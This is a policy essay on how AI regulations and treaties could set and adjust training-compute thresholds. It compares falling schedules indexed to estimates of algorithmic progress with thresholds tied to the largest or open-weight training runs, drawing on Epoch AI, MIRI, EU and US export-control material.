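An early example is Miotti's draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and require states to regulate those above 10^21. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes a single international body to develop advanced AI, also recommends lowering its threshold over time. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the most detailed draft. Barnett, one of its co-authors, builds on it in *The Closing Window*, which is about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

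| Proposal | Training banned above | Oversight below the ban | Who changes the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | From 10^21 | Member states, who meet in Geneva at least once a year; later an international agency |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of models older than the treaty | From 10^22 | A technical body, subject to a US and a Chinese veto |
| Barnett | A threshold without a figure | Monitoring of all chip clusters above a certain size | Unspecified |

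None of these proposals has a formula for lowering the threshold. Miotti recognises that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, but leaves the size of each cut to a yearly diplomatic meeting. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the governing council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can block a change. If the technical body lowers the threshold in an emergency and one of the two objects, the old, higher threshold returns after thirty days. An indexed threshold would instead keep falling unless both countries agreed to stop it. That seems better for a treaty whose members distrust each other, provided they can agree on the index at the start.

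Scher and colleagues rely more on stopping algorithmic progress than on lowering the threshold. They set the ban slightly below the compute used to train strong 2025 models, which leaves some margin, and they prohibit research that would make general AI systems more capable. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but a limit on training doesn't stop researchers from finding better methods on small machines. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) calculated that capping compute at the level used for OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations it catalogued. A limit of eight H100 chips would have had about the same effect.

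If the research ban failed, the limit on chips would have to fall as well. The draft allows people to keep up to sixteen H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, keeping the same assurance would mean cutting that allowance to about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the larger example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 but would need only about 1,000 two years later.

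Barnett concludes that the threshold must be lowered whenever developers could train a catastrophically dangerous model beneath it, and that lowering it will at some point stop working. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model, he writes, control through compute would probably become infeasible. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a method. On the worked schedule, a single H100 running for 90 days could reach the threshold by about spring 2033. A sixtyfold rate would have brought that date forward to spring 2026. The earlier date is hard to believe, which is a reason to doubt that the highest estimates describe sustained progress at this scale.

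Enforcement might fail well before then. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight treaty proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* to see which parts would still work as the threshold fell. They expect inspectors to keep control of declared facilities, and to keep tracking new chips, because only a handful of companies make them. Hidden facilities get harder to find as they get smaller. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. On the worked schedule, a developer has been able to reach the threshold with far fewer chips than that since October 2025. The analysis leaves out consumer chips and political obstacles, so enforcement would probably be harder than it suggests.

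A domestic reporting law can tolerate more of this, since most developers will declare themselves and cloud providers keep records. Even so, a regulator could reasonably set the floor at the smallest run it has some chance of detecting.

### Old models and small developers

The main weakness of a falling schedule is that it can cover models that never had the capability the legislature was worried about. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to figures used by Scher and colleagues. When the company released it in January 2025, the threshold on the yearly schedule was 3.3 × 10^25, about eight times higher. In October 2026 the threshold drops to 3.7 × 10^24, which brings R1 into scope even though the model hasn't changed. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and the schedule would cover all of them by spring 2028.

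The mistake is to compare an old model with a new threshold. The October 2026 threshold is based on the training methods of that date, whereas DeepSeek trained R1 with those of late 2024. If methods become three times as efficient each year, R1's compute was equivalent to about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 terms, roughly a sixth of the starting threshold. The law should compare each model with the threshold that applied when its developer trained it.

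Restricting each new threshold to models trained after it takes effect makes this correction and spares developers from duties they couldn't have foreseen. But developers have to keep dated records that a regulator can check, and some will start training runs early to qualify for the older, higher threshold. A bigger problem is that developers can improve an old model with new methods. Scher and colleagues' treaty faces this problem because anyone can download many of the existing models. It lets people keep using those models but bans further training of them above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. A domestic law could likewise count new training on an exempt model separately, with its own lower threshold. The regulator would still need the power to apply the rules to an old model that turned out to be dangerous.

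None of this helps small developers who train new models. By October 2029 the threshold in the worked schedule falls to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which 45 H100s, worth about $1.4 million at 2025 prices, could reach in 90 days. The law is meant to cover a startup that uses those chips with the best methods of 2029. But the formula assumes that every developer has the best methods, so a group without access to the leading companies' unpublished techniques will build a weaker model with the same compute and owe the same duties.

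Lighter duties near the threshold would reduce that burden. A developer might only have to register a model between one and ten times the threshold, with testing and security duties above that. But a tenfold band equals about two years of threefold annual progress, so models with the reference capability would come under full duties about two years late, and much of the schedule's benefit would be lost. The legislature could instead require registration from a tenth of the threshold and apply full duties at the threshold itself. Full duties would then apply on time, but small developers would have to register about two years sooner and the regulator would have many more registrations to process.

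Registration is a light burden only if legislators keep its requirements light. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require a developer using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to submit its training code and data and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The treaty's technical body may make exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, which would spare some harmless models. But officials would decide on exceptions for particular uses, so developers who depended on one would lose the predictability that a published formula is supposed to give them.

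## Can algorithmic progress be measured well enough to index a law to it?

A law that divides its compute threshold by a published index of algorithmic progress needs someone to calculate that index every year. Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they have to infer it from models' release dates, test scores and, when available, the amount of compute used. It is difficult to tell how much of a score came from better methods because developers adopted better methods and used more compute at the same time.

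The two rates used earlier, a doubling of efficiency every sixteen months or every nine, match older results for image recognition, whereas today's laws mainly cover language models. Hernandez and Brown arrived at sixteen months in 2020 by retraining 15 public models and finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, explains that such results depend on the performance level the researcher picks. If the level is easy, early models could have reached it with a little more compute, so better methods seem to have contributed little. If it is hard, early models might have needed almost unlimited compute, so better methods seem to explain nearly everything. Estimates for language models have the same problem.

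### Fitting errors to compute and date

The most widely quoted figure, about threefold a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the size, the amount of training data, the publication date and the error in predicting text from three standard collections. They then fitted a formula that is roughly

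prediction error = U / (N × p^t)^α + V / (D × d^t)^β.

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the number of years since the starting date, while the data determine the constants U, V, α and β. The interesting quantities are p and d, the yearly factors by which better methods raise the value of each parameter and each token. If p is 1.5, a model performs as if it had one and a half times as many parameters as a model of the same size from a year earlier. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the yearly factor of algorithmic progress is

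g = p × d.

By this method, the compute needed to reach a given error rate halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes g about 2.7, with a corresponding interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

The estimate covers only pre-training. Ho and colleagues also warn that their method can't measure progress reliably over short periods, which makes it a poor basis for a threshold that changes every year. The formula also treats all developers' methods as equally good on any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 work, accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the criticism could be devastating.

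### Putting different tests on one scale

Most tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Epoch AI researchers wrote with two colleagues from Google DeepMind, addresses this problem by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. A statistical model estimates each AI model's capability and each test's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it.

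The next step is to separate compute from methods, using the formula

capability = k × log(training compute) + b.

The number k shows how much capability extra compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the developer's methods and data. To estimate k, the researchers needed groups of models that differed in compute but shared the same methods. They had enough data for three such groups, all from Meta's Llama series and with four models each, which gave an average k of 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

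e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimate depends almost entirely on k, which measures how much capability extra compute adds. If it adds little, better methods must explain more of the improvement. The Llama 2 models alone imply fourfold progress a year and the Llama 3.1 models alone imply twentyfold, while the full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their central estimate also rose to about ninefold when they followed the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

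### Following the cheapest model

Another approach needs less mathematics. The researcher picks a score, finds the models that each reached it with less compute than any earlier model, plots their compute against their release dates and fits a line to the points. The slope gives the yearly rate of progress at that score.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also produced the detailed draft treaty, applies this method to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The scores come from the company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averages ten tests. The median rate of progress across score levels was 16-fold a year. An average weighted by the author's judgement was 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title.

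The estimates range from twofold a year at one level to about 30,000-fold at another. The steepest line starts with Grok 3, which the company xAI built using a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with an estimated fraction of that compute. The author concedes that methods didn't improve that much in a week. Leaving out Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, Llama 3.1 405B, lowers the average from 57-fold to 44-fold and doesn't change the median, so outliers aren't the whole explanation.

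Mistakes in the data are a more serious weakness. The method picks the model that used the least compute at each level, so underestimating a model's compute makes it look exceptionally efficient and pulls the line down. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports that a couple of wrong entries in Epoch AI's database pushed an early version of its result to about 200-fold. Its overall estimate, which also takes other research into account, is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

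### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how fast better methods let leading developers do more with a given amount of compute. Catching up is usually easier, because followers know the goal is possible and can train on the outputs of a stronger model, a technique called distillation. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with 3 per cent of the original's training compute. The sixfold estimate leaves out models known to be distilled, while the MIRI estimate includes them.

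A law whose threshold is meant to track a fixed level of capability needs the catch-up rate, because learning from a stronger model doesn't make a dangerous model any safer. Only one of the three estimates was designed to measure that rate, and it is the noisiest.

The estimates also count compute differently from the laws. Ho and colleagues count only pre-training, and the MIRI analysis mostly does too. The MIRI author believes later training adds less than 10 per cent for nearly all the models, but Erben and colleagues put it at about 20 per cent of the total for DeepSeek's R1. The AI Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, so a small model trained on a large one's outputs would have a higher total under the Act than in the MIRI data. An index built on the MIRI data would therefore understate such models' compute and lower the threshold too far.

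Newer models may also look better than they are because developers train them with popular tests in mind, or because they use more computation to answer questions.

### What three years of error do

The estimates lead to very different thresholds when applied to a starting figure of 10^26 FLOP.

| Estimate | What the researchers held fixed | Yearly factor | Reported range | Threshold after three years |
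|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Error in predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.8 to 6.3 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most capable models | Capability across 38 tests | 6 | 1 to 50 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, models with the best methods | Capability across 38 tests | 9 | 3 to 40 | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, median | Score on the Intelligence Index, 2023–2025 | 16 | 2 to 30,000 at single levels | 2.4 × 10^22 |
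| MIRI, weighted average | Score on the Intelligence Index, 2023–2025 | 60 | 2 to 30,000 at single levels | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The highest of these figures is also the October 2026 figure in the earlier schedule. Under the same chip assumptions, a developer would need about 150 H100s running for 90 days to reach the second highest, and a single H100 would reach the lowest in about two weeks.

If the index uses a yearly factor h when the true factor is g, then after t years the threshold is wrong by a factor of

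(h / g)^t.

If the estimate of annual progress is too high by a factor of 2, the threshold will be too low by a factor of 8 after three years, and an error of a factor of 20 would make it too low by a factor of 8,000. Even if the estimate by Ho and colleagues were the only one available, its confidence interval would put the threshold after three years anywhere from 3.9 × 10^23 to 1.7 × 10^25, a 45-fold spread.

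The yearly cap described earlier limits the damage, but it can also override the measurements. Most of the estimates in the table are above fivefold a year, so with a fivefold cap, any of those estimates would put the threshold at 8 × 10^23 after three years. If progress was really 16-fold a year, that threshold would be 33 times too high.

Some estimates of algorithmic progress are similar, but they don't show that independent methods agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists Epoch AI's halving time of eight months next to two other estimates that work out at six and seven and a half months. One of those two is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and the other is based on the falling price of using models, not the compute needed to train them. Ho's best guess for the rate of progress is now about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50, and he says his answer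 might change from day to day.

There is fairly good evidence that a threshold has to fall by at least half every year to keep tracking the same level of capability, but very little agreement on how much faster it has to fall. Halving a threshold of 10^26 every year would leave it at 1.25 × 10^25 after three years, which is 125 times too high if Ho's best guess is right.

### Do the gains hold at every scale?

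A single index also assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute on a small model as on a large one. Ho and colleagues doubted this, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes it only because there was too little data to test it.

The most direct test comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to account for Ho and colleagues' estimate that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small Transformers, removed or replaced one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference. The combined gain over an older design was about 8-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 22-fold. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for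 untested improvements, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

They found a likely source for the rest when they trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design for processing text, at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a lenient error level, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold, far more than the 7.2-fold estimate from Ho and colleagues.

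A change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data also produced a gain that grows with scale. By extrapolation, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, and these two changes made up 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

Algorithmic savings may vary with scale, which makes a falling threshold harder to index, because each cut moves the threshold towards smaller models, for which the savings may be smaller. For example, a new method might cut compute by a factor of 10 at 10^26 FLOP but only 3 at 10^23. A regulator who applied the first figure to a separate 10^23 threshold for biological models, like the one in President Biden's executive order, would lower it by a factor of 10 instead of 3. Each threshold would therefore need its own index.

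The choice of starting point also matters more because some gains grow with scale. A Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows every year that developers train bigger models, even if nobody invents anything. If the starting point is another Transformer, there may be no progress to measure. Leading developers had already adopted both of the big changes by late 2023, so a schedule that starts then shouldn't fall further because of them. The historical rate of threefold a year is weak evidence for the rate since then.

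The experiments were tiny, however. Epoch AI points out that an earlier version of the work drew conclusions about runs of 10^23 FLOP from runs of at most 10^18, and the EU's threshold is another hundred times higher. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test better data or training after the pre-training stage. Ho thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, partly because models kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute.

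Data improvements may help small models a great deal. The MIRI analysis compares two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. Some of that advantage comes from the newer model reasoning longer before it answers, but the comparison makes it hard to believe that small models have barely benefited from progress since 2023.

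### What an official index would need

Tax authorities can index thresholds to prices because official statisticians publish price indices by a set method on a set timetable, but no comparable index exists for algorithmic progress.

The law would first have to fix the method, including the reference capability, the tests, the way of counting compute and the rule for combining results. Existing measures change too often for that. Artificial Analysis resets its Intelligence Index from version to version, as the newsletter datamager describes, which makes even a one-year forecast hard to check. The MIRI author noted that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a September 2025 model that took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, scored 65.9. The forecast was that some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP by 29 September 2026. A critic who had called the method unreliable predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, close to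 the forecast. Checking either prediction requires the 2025 version of the index.

The forecast also suggests a way to measure the index A of the earlier formula directly, without multiplying yearly rates. A regulator could choose a reference model and look every year for the smallest training run that has matched it. If that run used 3 × 10^23 operations, A would be about 13. Errors wouldn't compound, since each year's figure starts from the same reference. If someone underestimates the compute of the smallest run threefold, the threshold is three times too low that year, and the next year's measurement can correct it. The index would still depend heavily on a single run, so the regulator might wait until two or three developers had matched the reference. It would also miss small models that could have been trained but hadn't been.

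The index also needs a regular publisher. Epoch AI comes closest, with its continuously updated Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. But that index measures capability, and converting it into a measure of efficiency would bring back all the uncertainty about k. Google DeepMind, whose models the law would cover, funded the December 2025 research, and MIRI campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, so a developer who disliked the result could accuse either source of bias.

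A government body would have better data. Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model's training compute and give the figure to the Commission's AI Office on request. Outside researchers can't demand these figures and often have to guess.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also get revised. The wrong database entries behind the 200-fold figure were one case. Whitfill also found a mistake in the code used by Ho and colleagues, although it barely changed the result. A recalculation with newer data widened their confidence interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. Such revisions are normal in research, but a company can't plan a training run around a legal threshold that changes with every correction. The law could set a date each year after which corrections count only towards the next figure.

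The hardest requirement to meet is resistance to manipulation. Erben and colleagues warn that developers may time their disclosures to influence a threshold. With an efficiency index, a company that wants a high threshold could avoid publishing scores for its most efficient small models. A company that underreports its compute to escape its own duties would make its model look very efficient, which would lower the threshold for everyone else. Training a model on test questions would also lower the threshold. Auditing only the few models that determine the index each year would cost much less than auditing every model.

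Regulators could also run experiments themselves. Erben and colleagues call evidence on efficiency at the frontier "prohibitively expensive" to obtain, and ask whether authorities could set aside resources for targeted studies of particular methods. Under the chip assumptions used earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 3,250 H100s for 90 days. Those chips would cost about $100 million to buy at 2025 prices, and a study would need at least one run for each method it tested.

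A run of 10^23 FLOP would need about 33 chips, worth roughly $1 million, for the same period. With a series of runs up to that size, a regulator could check directly what Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate, and see whether the savings were still growing. It would still have to extrapolate to 10^25, but over two orders of magnitude instead of five or more. But it could test only the methods it knew about, so unless leading companies had to disclose their unpublished techniques, the index would tend to lag behind those companies' progress.

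## Thresholds set relative to the largest training run

To make a threshold rise with the frontier, regulators need to know how much compute the largest training run used and have a formula that converts this figure into a threshold. They don't have to measure algorithmic progress. The appeal is mostly practical, since *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) suggests that linking thresholds to the largest runs may keep the number of regulated models manageable.

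### The formulas

Let F be the compute of the largest run to date. The simplest frontier-relative threshold is a fraction of F, such as

T = F / 10.

If the threshold is a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, the law covers every model trained with more than that. The choice of a tenth is a policy decision. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) also examines cut-offs at about a third and a thirtieth.

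A top-N rule covers the N largest training runs in a given period, so the threshold T is the compute of the Nth largest run. Epoch AI uses such a rule in its database, where it labels a model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute when it was released.

A trend line is the falling schedule turned upside down. The regulator estimates the yearly compute growth G from many runs and raises a starting threshold T0 at that rate:

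T(t) = T0 × G^t.

Epoch AI similarly wrote that monitoring thresholds might have to rise if training compute kept growing fourfold a year.

Epoch AI's estimates for individual models show how a threshold set as a fraction of the largest training run differs from one that follows a trend line. The trend line below starts at a tenth of GPT-4's compute and grows 4.5-fold a year.

| Date | Largest run to date | F (FLOP) | F / 10 | Trend line |
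|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| February 2025, before Grok 3 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| February 2025, after Grok 3 | Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

Both formulas raise the threshold about twentyfold over the two years. But the trend line rises steadily, while F/10 stays flat for fourteen months and then jumps ninefold in a day.

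### What one very large run does

Epoch AI gives compute estimates for 25 models above 10^25 FLOP. Nineteen of them, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, used less than 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so they would be below F/10 once xAI had released Grok 3. Of the models that came out before Grok 3, only Gemini 1.0 Ultra would have stayed above the threshold, and by less than 10%, well within the error of its estimate. If one company had trained a model with slightly more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Gemini 1.0 Ultra would have fallen below the threshold too, and developers would no longer have had duties for any of the earlier models.

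A law can avoid this by classifying each model once. Kumar and Manning describe a rule under which the regulator notes the largest model at the start of a three-month period and applies the resulting threshold to every model trained in those three months. Under this rule, Grok 3 would have affected the threshold only for later models. The drawback is that the regulator's list keeps growing unless duties expire after a fixed number of years.

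Another remedy is to replace F with the median of the three largest runs. Just before Grok 3 came out, the three largest were Gemini 1.0 Ultra, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and their median was 3.8 × 10^25. Grok 3 would have raised the median only to Gemini's 5.0 × 10^25, so the threshold would have gone from 3.8 × 10^24 to 5.0 × 10^24 instead of jumping ninefold. It would have risen to about 1.5 × 10^25 only after a second developer reached the frontier, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, for which Epoch AI has a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26.

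A top-N rule is also fairly robust, because a single huge run pushes only one other model out of the group. On Epoch AI's list, which ends in mid-2025, the tenth-largest run used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the twentieth used 1.2 × 10^25. But nobody knows which runs are a year's ten largest until the year is over, and by then the developers have finished training, so it is too late to impose duties before the models exist. A legislature could avoid this by using the previous year's tenth-largest run as this year's threshold. It would also have to decide whether to count versions of one model separately, which could let a single company fill most of the places.

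### How many models each kind of threshold covers

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models above fixed and relative thresholds until 2028. They start with the total compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of a 3.4-fold forecast and the 6.3-fold growth in Epoch AI's historical data, with three times as much weight on the forecast. They assume that developers spend 40 per cent of this compute on training models they release, falling to 30 per cent from 2027.

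Kumar and Manning then divide the training compute among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, the models in each size band received roughly ten times as much compute in total as models a tenth their size. About 90 per cent of compute therefore went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. Kumar and Manning assume that this pattern continues and that the largest run takes between 5 and 50 per cent of the year's training compute. Their program adds models of random size to each band until the band's compute runs out. They ran it 1,000 times to get a median and a 90 per cent interval.

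| End of year | Models above 10^25, total | Models above 10^26, total | New models within a factor of ten of the largest, that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 31 (23–39) |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning project that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, while a relative threshold would capture a steady 14 to 16 a year. The difference is smaller than these figures suggest, because the first is a running total and the second is a yearly count. The medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028, roughly three times the 15 under the relative threshold. If models stayed in scope after release, a regulator using the relative threshold would have about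 60 on its list after four years.

The steady count is also closer to an assumption than to a finding. A rough version of the calculation is

number of models near the largest ≈ *b* / (*m* × *r*),

where *b* is the share of training compute that goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest, *m* is the largest run's own share, and *r* is the average size of those models relative to the largest. With *b* at 90 per cent, *m* at 16 per cent (the middle of Kumar and Manning's range on a logarithmic scale) and *r* at 0.4, the answer is about 14. Total compute doesn't appear in the formula, so the count stays flat however fast the industry grows. It changes when the industry becomes more or less concentrated. If the largest run takes only 5 per cent of training compute, the formula gives 45 models, and if it takes half, the formula gives four or five.

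The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was less steady in the past. In Epoch AI's data it was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. For 2024 the forecasting model gives 31, because the largest model of that year, GPT-4o, was smaller than Gemini 1.0 Ultra and many developers caught up. So the number of models covered by a relative threshold can double in a year when no developer trains a new largest model.

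Kumar and Manning report that their intervals contain every historical count from 2020 to 2023. This is a weak test, because they fitted the model to data from the same years and the intervals are wide. They caution that the database leaves out many smaller models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives an idea of the gap. At least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were prominent enough to count as notable. The data are much more complete near the frontier, which is a small advantage for any threshold that stays there.

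Epoch AI made its own projection from the same database, using trends in spending on the largest run, the number of notable models a year and the number near the frontier. In its median scenario, about 10 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by the start of 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 if investment stalls and 528 if a trillion-dollar computing cluster is built. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2027 is 47, compared with Epoch AI's 80, although both forecasts use the same data. Under both, a fixed threshold of 10^26, the figure in the American state laws, will very likely cover dozens of models within a few years.

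Epoch AI is less sure that the number of models near the frontier will stay constant. Its median projection for 2030 is 11 models trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, but its scenarios range from 3 to 56.

The evidence so far is consistent with these forecasts but is only a weak test of them. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had listed 33 models above 10^25 and couldn't rule out another 22, so Kumar and Manning's low estimate of 32 for the end of that year was too low. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to cross 10^25 within months, which is consistent with Kumar and Manning's median of 32 new models for 2026 but also with a much higher number. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment described "only a few" models at 10^26, which is closer to Kumar and Manning's 7 than to Epoch AI's 10. Counts above 10^26 remain uncertain because the developers that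 train such models rarely publish their compute.

### The advice to the European Commission

The fullest proposal for running a frontier-relative threshold comes from Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They think regulators should use compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability, mainly because training compute has been growing faster than algorithmic efficiency, as far as anyone can measure, and because authorities can assess only so many models. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007, so it is hard to staff an office around a fixed threshold.

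Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 covers previous-generation models that probably don't pose systemic risk. The new figure would suit their purpose only briefly. The median forecasts of Epoch AI and of Kumar and Manning both have the number of models above 10^26 passing through the range of 10 to 20 during 2026. Erben and colleagues accept this, so they care less about the threshold's value than about the procedure for changing it.

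That procedure is a review twice a year by the enforcement authority, with advice from technical experts. The reviewers would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much more capable recent models are, and what is known about efficiency. If the compute of the largest runs grows four- to fivefold a year, it roughly doubles in six months, so a threshold that is right in January is about half as high relative to the largest runs by July. Erben and colleagues therefore want each review to allow for that doubling in advance, which would make the threshold somewhat too high just after each review.

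Developers' training runs usually last two to six months, so the authority could help them plan by publishing the range it expects for future thresholds. If thresholds grew four- to fivefold a year, one set at 10^26 in late 2025 would rise to 4 to 5 × 10^26 after one year and 1.6 to 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. The projections wouldn't be binding, so the authority could still react to a breakthrough.

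Erben and colleagues would also raise the threshold if evaluations kept finding that the covered models pose little risk. They would lower it only as a last resort, when other regulatory tools have failed to deal with capabilities that spread to smaller models, because a lower threshold would cover many old models. If efficiency improved faster than compute grew, they think regulators would have to lower the threshold and probably add a condition about when a model was developed.

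They compare three ways of making the changes.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, such as a tenth of the largest known run | Adjusts automatically | Uncertain for developers' planning; open to strategic disclosure; misses efficiency gains |
| Review at fixed intervals | Time to consult industry and weigh evidence on risk | Developers can time releases and disclosures around it; may be too slow |
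| Ongoing assessment by an expert body | Quick, and builds lasting expertise | Needs many skilled staff; developers may face sudden duties; also open to strategic disclosure |

Erben and colleagues lean towards ongoing assessment, with the regular twice-yearly reviews and the option of an extra one when something unexpected happens. They argue that a permanent body would notice trends that a periodic committee would miss, learn how compute relates to capability, and be able to work with its counterparts abroad. They also suggest a minimum period between changes to give developers some stability.

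These are good reasons, but they fit poorly with the rest of the study. The case for raising the threshold rests largely on a shortage of staff, yet ongoing assessment is the method that needs the most staff. A regulator short of experts might do better to let a formula set a provisional threshold, which it could override at the six-monthly review. This is compatible with the view of Erben and colleagues, who describe formulas and regular reviews as complementary.

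### A limit tied to open models

One American export control contained a moving compute limit, although the limit followed the largest open-weight model, meaning a model whose weights anyone can download. The Biden administration issued this rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in its last week. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, required a licence to send the weights of certain closed models abroad, and would normally refuse one for most countries outside a group of 18 close partners.

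The basic limit was 10^26 operations. The bureau explained that controlling smaller models would achieve nothing, because developers had already stored their weights all over the world and foreign sources offered similar models. It left open-weight models uncontrolled "for now", having found none above 10^26.

The moving part followed from the same reasoning. If anyone can download a model of a certain size, restricting the export of closed models below that size does little good. So the rule exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the most compute-intensive open-weight model. With O as the compute of that open model, a closed model trained with C operations needed a licence if

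C > the larger of 10^26 and O.

A similar formula applied to models built by further training an open-weight model. According to a legal summary in the National Law Review, the controls covered such a model only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the compute of the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. These two figures are equal when the most advanced open-weight model used 10^26 operations, so this limit and the previous one would have started to rise at the same point.

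In January 2025 the largest open-weight model with a training compute estimate on Epoch AI's list was Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the limit stayed at 10^26. If a company had then published the weights of a model trained with as much compute as Grok 3, the limit would have risen to 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4 would later have been free of export controls.

The reference quantity in this design is easier to check than most, because anyone can count the parameters of an open model. The design's weakness is that it uses compute as a proxy for capability. The bureau noted that closed developers had proprietary methods that got more capability out of the same compute, so a closed model could be well ahead of the largest open one and still fall under the limit. A company could also raise the limit for everyone by publishing one very large, inefficient model. The bureau's chip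 controls made this harder for a foreign company, since training at that scale requires advanced chips, but they did nothing to prevent an American company from doing it.

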